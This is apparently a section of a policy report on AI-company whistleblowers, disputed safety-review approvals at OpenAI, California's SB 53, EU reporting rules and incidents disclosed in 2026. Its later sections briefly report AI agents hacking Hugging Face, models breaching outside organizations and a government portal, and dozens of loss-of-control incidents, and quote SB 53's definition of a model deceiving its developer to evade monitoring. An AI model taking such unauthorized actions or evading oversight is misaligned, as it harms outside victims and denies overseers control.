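OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, also asked about the directors who received the memo. Sutskever said the process that led to the dismissal was rushed and the board was inexperienced. He recalled that Toner had published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, a competitor, and he thought this was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board. Eddy seemed to be suggesting that Toner favoured Anthropic. Sutskever's answers also help Toner a little, because they show that someone who was hardly her ally shared her view of Altman.

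### The disputed safety approvals

Two of the allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint panel with Microsoft. Press accounts sometimes run them together, although they involve different products and different listeners. (The GPT-4 test in India, which Altman left out of a board briefing, is a separate matter.)

| | GPT-4 features | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| When | Winter of 2022 | 2023 |
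| Who says Altman misled them | OpenAI's directors | Mira Murati |
| What he allegedly said | The panel had approved three new features | OpenAI's lawyers had said the model did not need to go to the panel |
| What the accuser says was true | The panel had approved only one | The lawyers had not said so |

The excerpt from Keach Hagey's book made the claim about the features public in 2025. According to the excerpt, Toner asked for proof of the approvals and found that two were missing. Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, says that she and McCauley later testified that Altman had told them a new model had cleared its safety review when it had not. The report does not name the model, but the two former directors were probably describing the same episode.

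If their account is right, this is the clearest case of someone giving OpenAI's board false information about a particular safety check. It is a specific example of what Toner had described only vaguely in May 2024. But the episode shows a false statement about a check rather than a skipped check, and the board was not misled for long, because she discovered the problem while it was still considering the release. The panel's approval records would show how many features it had approved by the date of the meeting, and a message or minute recording Altman's words would show whether he claimed more.

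The GPT-4 Turbo case is potentially more serious because OpenAI did release that model. The company announced it on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. Sutskever's memo had a section titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The title refers to Jason Kwon, one of the company's senior lawyers, and to the safety panel, the DSB.

In a video deposition played to the jury on 6 May 2026, Murati herself said Altman had told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the panel. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that when asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

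Murati is a strong firsthand witness to what Altman told her. She is also less obviously hostile to him than the directors. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board to justify the dismissal more fully. She called her criticism of him mostly "management related". However, she now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

Her answer is consistent with Altman having misunderstood what Kwon told him. Murati could know that the two men's accounts differed, but whether Altman lied depends on what he believed. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster, cheaper version of a model the panel had already reviewed, so a lawyer could reasonably have been unsure whether it met the panel's unpublished threshold for a new review.

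Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went much further than Murati, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Molo put this to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor testifying as an expert on nonprofits, who said a board could not accept such conduct. But Schizer's task was to give an opinion assuming Molo's facts were true, as Piedmont Exedra pointed out, so his answer is not evidence that they were.

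Asked about this in his deposition, Sutskever said he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the panel or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he added. He said secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". He had learned no new facts that changed his view of Altman, but he had learned that he should have checked.

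So the memo's author could not confirm whether OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review that its rules required, which is the most important thing readers might infer from the memo. If it did, the release would be an incident with an exact date and far more users than the India test. Murati may instead have discovered the discrepancy and sent the model to the panel anyway, in which case no check was skipped. Her testimony that Altman misled her is consistent with both possibilities.

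### Altman's reply and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that when Molo said people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered that he had heard people say that. He said he disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest.

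This was a denial of the general charge, but the answers quoted in these press accounts do not explain what he thought the panel had approved or what Kwon had told him, the points on which a denial could be checked. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted that Molo spent part of his time on other subjects, including OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman had a stake, such as the fusion company Helion.

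The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, Tabios (2026) reported on 19 May in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict does not clear Altman of misleading the board about safety. Musk was suing over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit purpose, and the testimony about safety reviews was meant to damage Altman's credibility. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe, but they could have believed Murati completely and still found against Musk.

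A month before these witnesses appeared, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote about 16,000 words on whether he could be trusted. They treated his dismissal as a key to understanding him, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. In *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss how the article connects his dealings with investors, regulators and world leaders.

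The article added detail on the India test and the computing power given to the superalignment team. Otherwise, the press and the trial drew heavily on the same few people. Hagey, the two New Yorker reporters and Musk's lawyers all had reason to seek out Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati. The trial added sworn testimony, in which a lawyer asked Sutskever how he knew what he claimed.

### Suchir Balaji on training data

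Less senior former staff also continued to speak publicly, usually about matters they had worked on. Suchir Balaji, who left OpenAI in August 2024 after nearly four years, had helped gather and organize the internet text used to train its models. In an interview published by The New York Times on 23 October, he said the company had broken copyright law.

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and one test is whether the copy harms the market for the original. In an essay on his website, Balaji argued that ChatGPT failed this test because it competed with the sources it had been trained on. His example was Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, which lost traffic after ChatGPT appeared. He also tried to estimate how much of the information in a model's output came from its training data.

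OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that fair use protected this. The company had not hidden the basic practice. It had told a House of Lords committee, in evidence published in January 2024, that it would be impossible to train leading models without copyrighted material. Balaji's position made him a valuable witness on how OpenAI collected the data, but his essay relied on public information, and it was for the courts to decide whether the practice was lawful.

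The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over the same issue, named Balaji in a court filing on 18 November as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died eight days later, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute. Balaji never testified, so nobody could ask him under oath about anything he had seen at OpenAI that was not in his essay.

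### The brief of twelve former employees

The twelve former employees who offered a brief in Musk's case on 11 April 2025 included four of the named signers of the right-to-warn letter: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. In the brief, which concerned OpenAI's plan to restructure, they argued that nonprofit control was essential to the company's mission and that removing it would betray people who had joined because of it.

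The brief's new facts were about what OpenAI had told its own staff. The former employees said the company had used its structure to recruit people, and that at a staff meeting in late 2020 Altman had called the nonprofit's oversight "paramount" for putting safety and broad benefits ahead of short-term profit. These accounts are fairly convincing because they are firsthand and come from people with several different jobs. The brief gave evidence of a promise but did not describe a safety event that OpenAI had hidden.

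OpenAI responded that the nonprofit would remain. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the company, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The judge refused the brief, but one of the twelve, former OpenAI policy researcher Rosie Campbell, testified at the trial in 2026.

In June 2025, two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of press reports, letters and legal documents on OpenAI's restructuring, its safety practices, and Altman's conduct and investments. It is useful mainly as an index to those sources.

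### Steven Adler's criticisms

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for about four years, first on product safety and later on tests for dangerous capabilities. He left in November 2024 and announced his departure on X in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. This was at most a concern about process, but he became more specific over the year.

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI had said it would test specially trained versions of its models to find out how much help a determined person could get from them in dangerous fields such as biology. According to the newspaper, it had done so only in a limited way, with an older model. Adler said that if the company was not keeping this commitment, the public deserved to know.

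This is unusually easy to check, because OpenAI publishes reports on its tests and could list which models it had trained in this way. The company answered that there was no agreed way to do such testing, that it was confident in its methods, and that it described them in its reports. It did not say it had run the tests on its newest models. If the promise covered those models, OpenAI would have skipped a promised check each time it released one without the test. However, Adler made his criticism conditional and did not claim inside knowledge of a particular omission.

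In October, Adler responded in a New York Times opinion article to Altman's announcement that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Altman had said that OpenAI had been able to reduce the serious mental health risks to users. Adler wrote that in 2021, when he led product safety, his team found that a text adventure game built on OpenAI's technology had become full of sexual fantasies, some involving children. Users often began these stories, but the AI sometimes steered towards them itself. One analysis classed more than 30 per cent of players' conversations as explicitly lewd.

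Sexual stories involving children are a plain example of harm from a product, and Adler had been in charge of dealing with them. Journalists had already reported on the game, AI Dungeon, in 2021, and on OpenAI's demand that its makers stop such content. Adler added the percentage and an insider's view of how seriously the company took the problem.

Above all, Adler asked for evidence that the mental health risks had really fallen. OpenAI had just published an estimate that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of possible suicidal planning and 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Adler welcomed the figures but pointed out that OpenAI had given none for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether they had improved.

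### The other companies

Named insiders at the other large AI companies disclosed much less in these years. The best example came in July 2024, when Neel Nanda, who had signed the right-to-warn letter, confirmed on LessWrong that he had a non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic and that its terms had forbidden him to mention it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had included such clauses in some severance agreements, that it was removing them, and that people who had signed were free to say so. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, the terms themselves had kept the practice hidden, though Nanda did not describe a threat to equity he had already earned.

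Nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed an internal letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its contracts with military organizations. TIME reported on the letter that August without naming the signatories. Google's military contracts had already been in the news. In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker said he had resigned from xAI after the company told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased model below some of OpenAI's. His account is evidence about xAI's tolerance of dissent, but not about risk.

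The small number of named disclosures is weak evidence about how safe these companies were. OpenAI's public crisis gave its former staff and directors a reason to speak, and the company had released many of them from promises not to criticize it. Journalists were also looking for people who had left the company.

The most revealing disclosure from Meta had no named source. In August 2025 the journalist Jeff Horwitz published extracts from an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what Meta's chatbots could say. It allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed those passages after Horwitz asked about them. The document did not show that such conversations had taken place, but it did show that Meta staff, including the company's lawyers and chief ethicist, had approved the rule in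 writing.

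## Rules on reporting incidents and protecting employees since 2024

The right-to-warn letter said that AI companies had almost no duty to tell anyone about the dangers they found, and that the law mainly protected employees who reported something illegal. Since then, OpenAI has expanded its policy for raising concerns, California has passed SB 53, and the European Union has extended its whistleblower rules to AI. A bill in the US Senate has stalled. SB 53 protects some employees, but it would not have required OpenAI to report the India test, the 2023 intrusion or the security hole that Saunders described.

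### OpenAI's policy for raising concerns

OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, when the letter appeared. The web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* dates the line to April 2024, but Warren and Trahan's letter to Altman dates it to March.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised on 12 January 2026, states that employees, interns and contractors are always free to report to an outside authority, such as the SEC, Congress or California's attorney general, without notifying OpenAI first. In 2024, Stephen Kohn had alleged that OpenAI's contracts required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

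OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigate, and normally give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, such as a gap in testing or a failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation, and its policy sets no deadline for it.

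Suppose the invented company with the chatbot for nurses had the same policy. If a manager had deliberately broken company rules by skipping the dosing test on 3 March, that would be misconduct, and investigators would collect documents and interview people. If the team had forgotten the test, a report might count only as a safety concern. The compliance team could then decide that the right people had approved the release and close the matter without finding out who knew about the missing test.

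The letter called for a reporting process whose anonymity staff could verify, with a route to an independent organization. OpenAI says it cannot see metadata that would identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line, but the policy gives staff no way to verify this, and the company's own compliance team manages the line. The policy also lists media leaks as misconduct, so OpenAI has not accepted the letter's principle on public disclosure as a last resort.

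AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had sent OpenAI's leaders its criticisms of the previous version, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for. AIWI also had little to compare the policy with. In a survey of five companies for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI pointed to a public policy, while at least two others said theirs were private. Anthropic has published a policy, which AIWI describes as partial, for reporting breaches of its own rules on managing risk.

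### What SB 53 makes companies report

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have extra duties.

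Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
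- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

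A company has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue it for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The public may still learn very little from these reports, even if companies file every one on time. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined, so the public may never find out which company was involved in an incident.

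SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that skips a check promised in its framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt, although it does not have to report the violation. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

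Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group was arguing against using SB 53 as a national model, but the law's text supports its point, since it requires companies to describe how they approach outside assessments but not to commission any.

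### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for reporting a problem or use a contract to stop them. The protections cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

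This closes part of the gap the letter described, because a covered employee can report a grave danger even if the company has done nothing illegal. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety teams could therefore report that her company had broken its framework, but she might have no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press.

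A covered employee who suffers retaliation has a fairly strong position in court. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. OpenAI's directors learned about the India test by chance. A duty to share employees' reports with them regularly could have informed them of it, if somebody had filed one. OpenAI's policy does not mention monthly updates for safety concerns.

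### Three earlier cases under SB 53

Suppose SB 53 had been in force from 2022, and that OpenAI counted as a large frontier developer and GPT-4 as a frontier model. The assumption about GPT-4 may be wrong, since OpenAI never published how much computing power it used to train the model.

| Case | Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Would SB 53 have protected the employee? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | No | Perhaps for telling a director, but not for telling a newspaper |
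| 2023 intrusion | No | Perhaps for telling the FBI or the board, but not for telling a newspaper |
| Saunders's access-control claim | No | Probably for a safety employee who told the attorney general; doubtful for Saunders's testimony after he left |

The India test would not have been reportable under SB 53, because there is no evidence that it injured anyone and the law's list of critical safety incidents includes neither hostile messages nor skipped reviews. If OpenAI had promised in its framework that the joint panel would review such tests, skipping the review might have been a violation. OpenAI could have replied that Microsoft ran the test and skipped the review. SB 53 places its duties on companies that train frontier models, and Microsoft had not trained the model it tested.

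SB 53 might have protected the employee who told Tasha McCauley about the test, since a director arguably has authority over the company's staff. The employee would also have needed a job that involved the relevant risks, and a reasonable belief that OpenAI had broken its framework or created a catastrophic danger. The law would not have protected Kokotajlo, because he spoke to The New York Times after he had left.

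The hacker in the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stole messages but did not reach the models. Under the newer rules, even the theft of GPT-4 would not have been reportable as unauthorized access to its weights unless it had caused death or injury, so OpenAI could still have decided not to inform the authorities. To be protected, an employee who told the FBI would have needed to connect the stolen messages to a broken security commitment or a catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult.

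Leopold Aschenbrenner might have had a better case. His safety work may have made him a covered employee, and he took his warning to the board rather than the press. If his memo qualified for protection and he could show that it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway, and its spokesperson's statement that his concerns did not lead to his departure would not have been enough.

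Saunders described a security hole but did not allege that anyone had used it, so there was no incident to report. But SB 53 requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it protects unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company, and to follow that framework. If hundreds of engineers could get past the controls OpenAI had promised, the company may have been violating its framework, and an employee could have told the attorney general.

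It is debatable whether Saunders's research on understanding and controlling AI systems would have made him a covered employee. If not, the general whistleblower law could still have protected a report that OpenAI was violating its framework. He had already left OpenAI when he testified to the Senate. Even for a current employee, it is unclear whether testimony to Congress would count as a report to a "federal authority", because SB 53 does not define the term.

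### The stalled federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The bill was still in committee in July 2026 and had no legal force. The unofficial tracker PolicySoup listed no further activity (*AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

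The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities as well as those who report violations, so it would fit Saunders's claim better than SB 53 does. Employees could take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). An employee who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then sue in federal court if the department did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and employers could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

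In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office justifies the bill by citing AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements. Twenty-two groups have backed the bill. It addresses retaliation, so it would make revealing an incident safer for an employee but would not require the company to reveal it.

### The EU's channel and whistleblower rules

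The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, launched an anonymous reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*. The tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose AI model or of certain other AI systems. The office aims to tell them within three months, or six in exceptional cases, what it has done about their report. It later added a complaint tool for other individuals and organizations, as CADE Project's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* reported.

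For the first eight months, the reporting tool offered confidentiality but no automatic legal protection against retaliation. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the EU's Whistleblower Directive did not cover breaches of the AI Act as such until 2 August 2026, although it could already apply in some cases involving product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

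The directive can protect more people and more kinds of disclosure than SB 53. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, it can cover former employees and contractors, and sometimes people who go to the press. A public disclosure may be protected if the authorities or the company failed to act in time on an earlier report, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

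These conditions are close to what the letter's signers wanted. An OpenAI employee in Ireland who reported a breach of the AI Act and got no response within the legal time limit might then be protected if they told a newspaper. A colleague in San Francisco who did the same would have no protection under SB 53, and OpenAI could treat the disclosure as a media leak. The directive protects only reports about breaches of EU law, however, so an employee who discovers a danger that the law does not address could still be unprotected.

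### How incidents became public in 2026

Four cases in 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly the public or the authorities learn about incidents at AI companies. The table gives a range where only the month is known.

| Event | When it happened | Who disclosed it | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July | 3 days, then 8 days, after the activity ended |
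| Breaches of three outside organizations by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Event at Google | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | Three to five months |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August; the Australian government received a report in September | Two to four months |

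The dates for Hugging Face come from IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* and Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that July.

A company may not notice an incident right away, so the delay before it reports can be longer than the time it knowingly stayed silent. In the Medicare case, at least a month passed before OpenAI knew, and the report then took anywhere from a day to almost two months to reach the government. SB 53's 15-day limit starts when the company discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring can comply with the law and still report an incident long after it happened.

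All of these disclosures were much faster than those of the India test, which took at least a year and a half to become public, and the 2023 intrusion, which took more than a year. The Hugging Face case came out quickly at least partly because an outside victim detected the intrusion and was free to announce it. In 2023, OpenAI was itself the victim and could choose whether to disclose the intrusion.

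Nothing public indicates that an insider revealed any of the four events, although the press report about Google may have relied on one. Insiders still spoke out in other ways. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the alarm in September when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill all humans". The warning was a prediction about AI and did not expose a particular event.

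A state investigation seems to have revealed more than any insider did. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If that is right, the public had not heard about more than 50 of them. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported OpenAI's reply that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for something every major AI lab had identified.

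Bonta based the case on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. He did not base it on a failure to report under SB 53. The state had already said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

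### California's proposed changes

The July intrusion led even OpenAI to ask for a stronger SB 53. In August the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal Engadget quotes would not lower the reporting threshold.

On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to widen the reporting rules to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", and the recommendations appeared two months later. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals to cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and to extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The proposals would also require independent auditors to test AI models, which could uncover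 a skipped check without an employee having to reveal it.

These changes could have protected Kokotajlo and Saunders for reporting to the attorney general after they left OpenAI, though still not for speaking to a newspaper. But if California adds only loss-of-control incidents to the reporting rules, companies still won't have to report cases like the India test, in which people skipped a review, or the 2023 intrusion, in which a human hacker stole information.

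Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.
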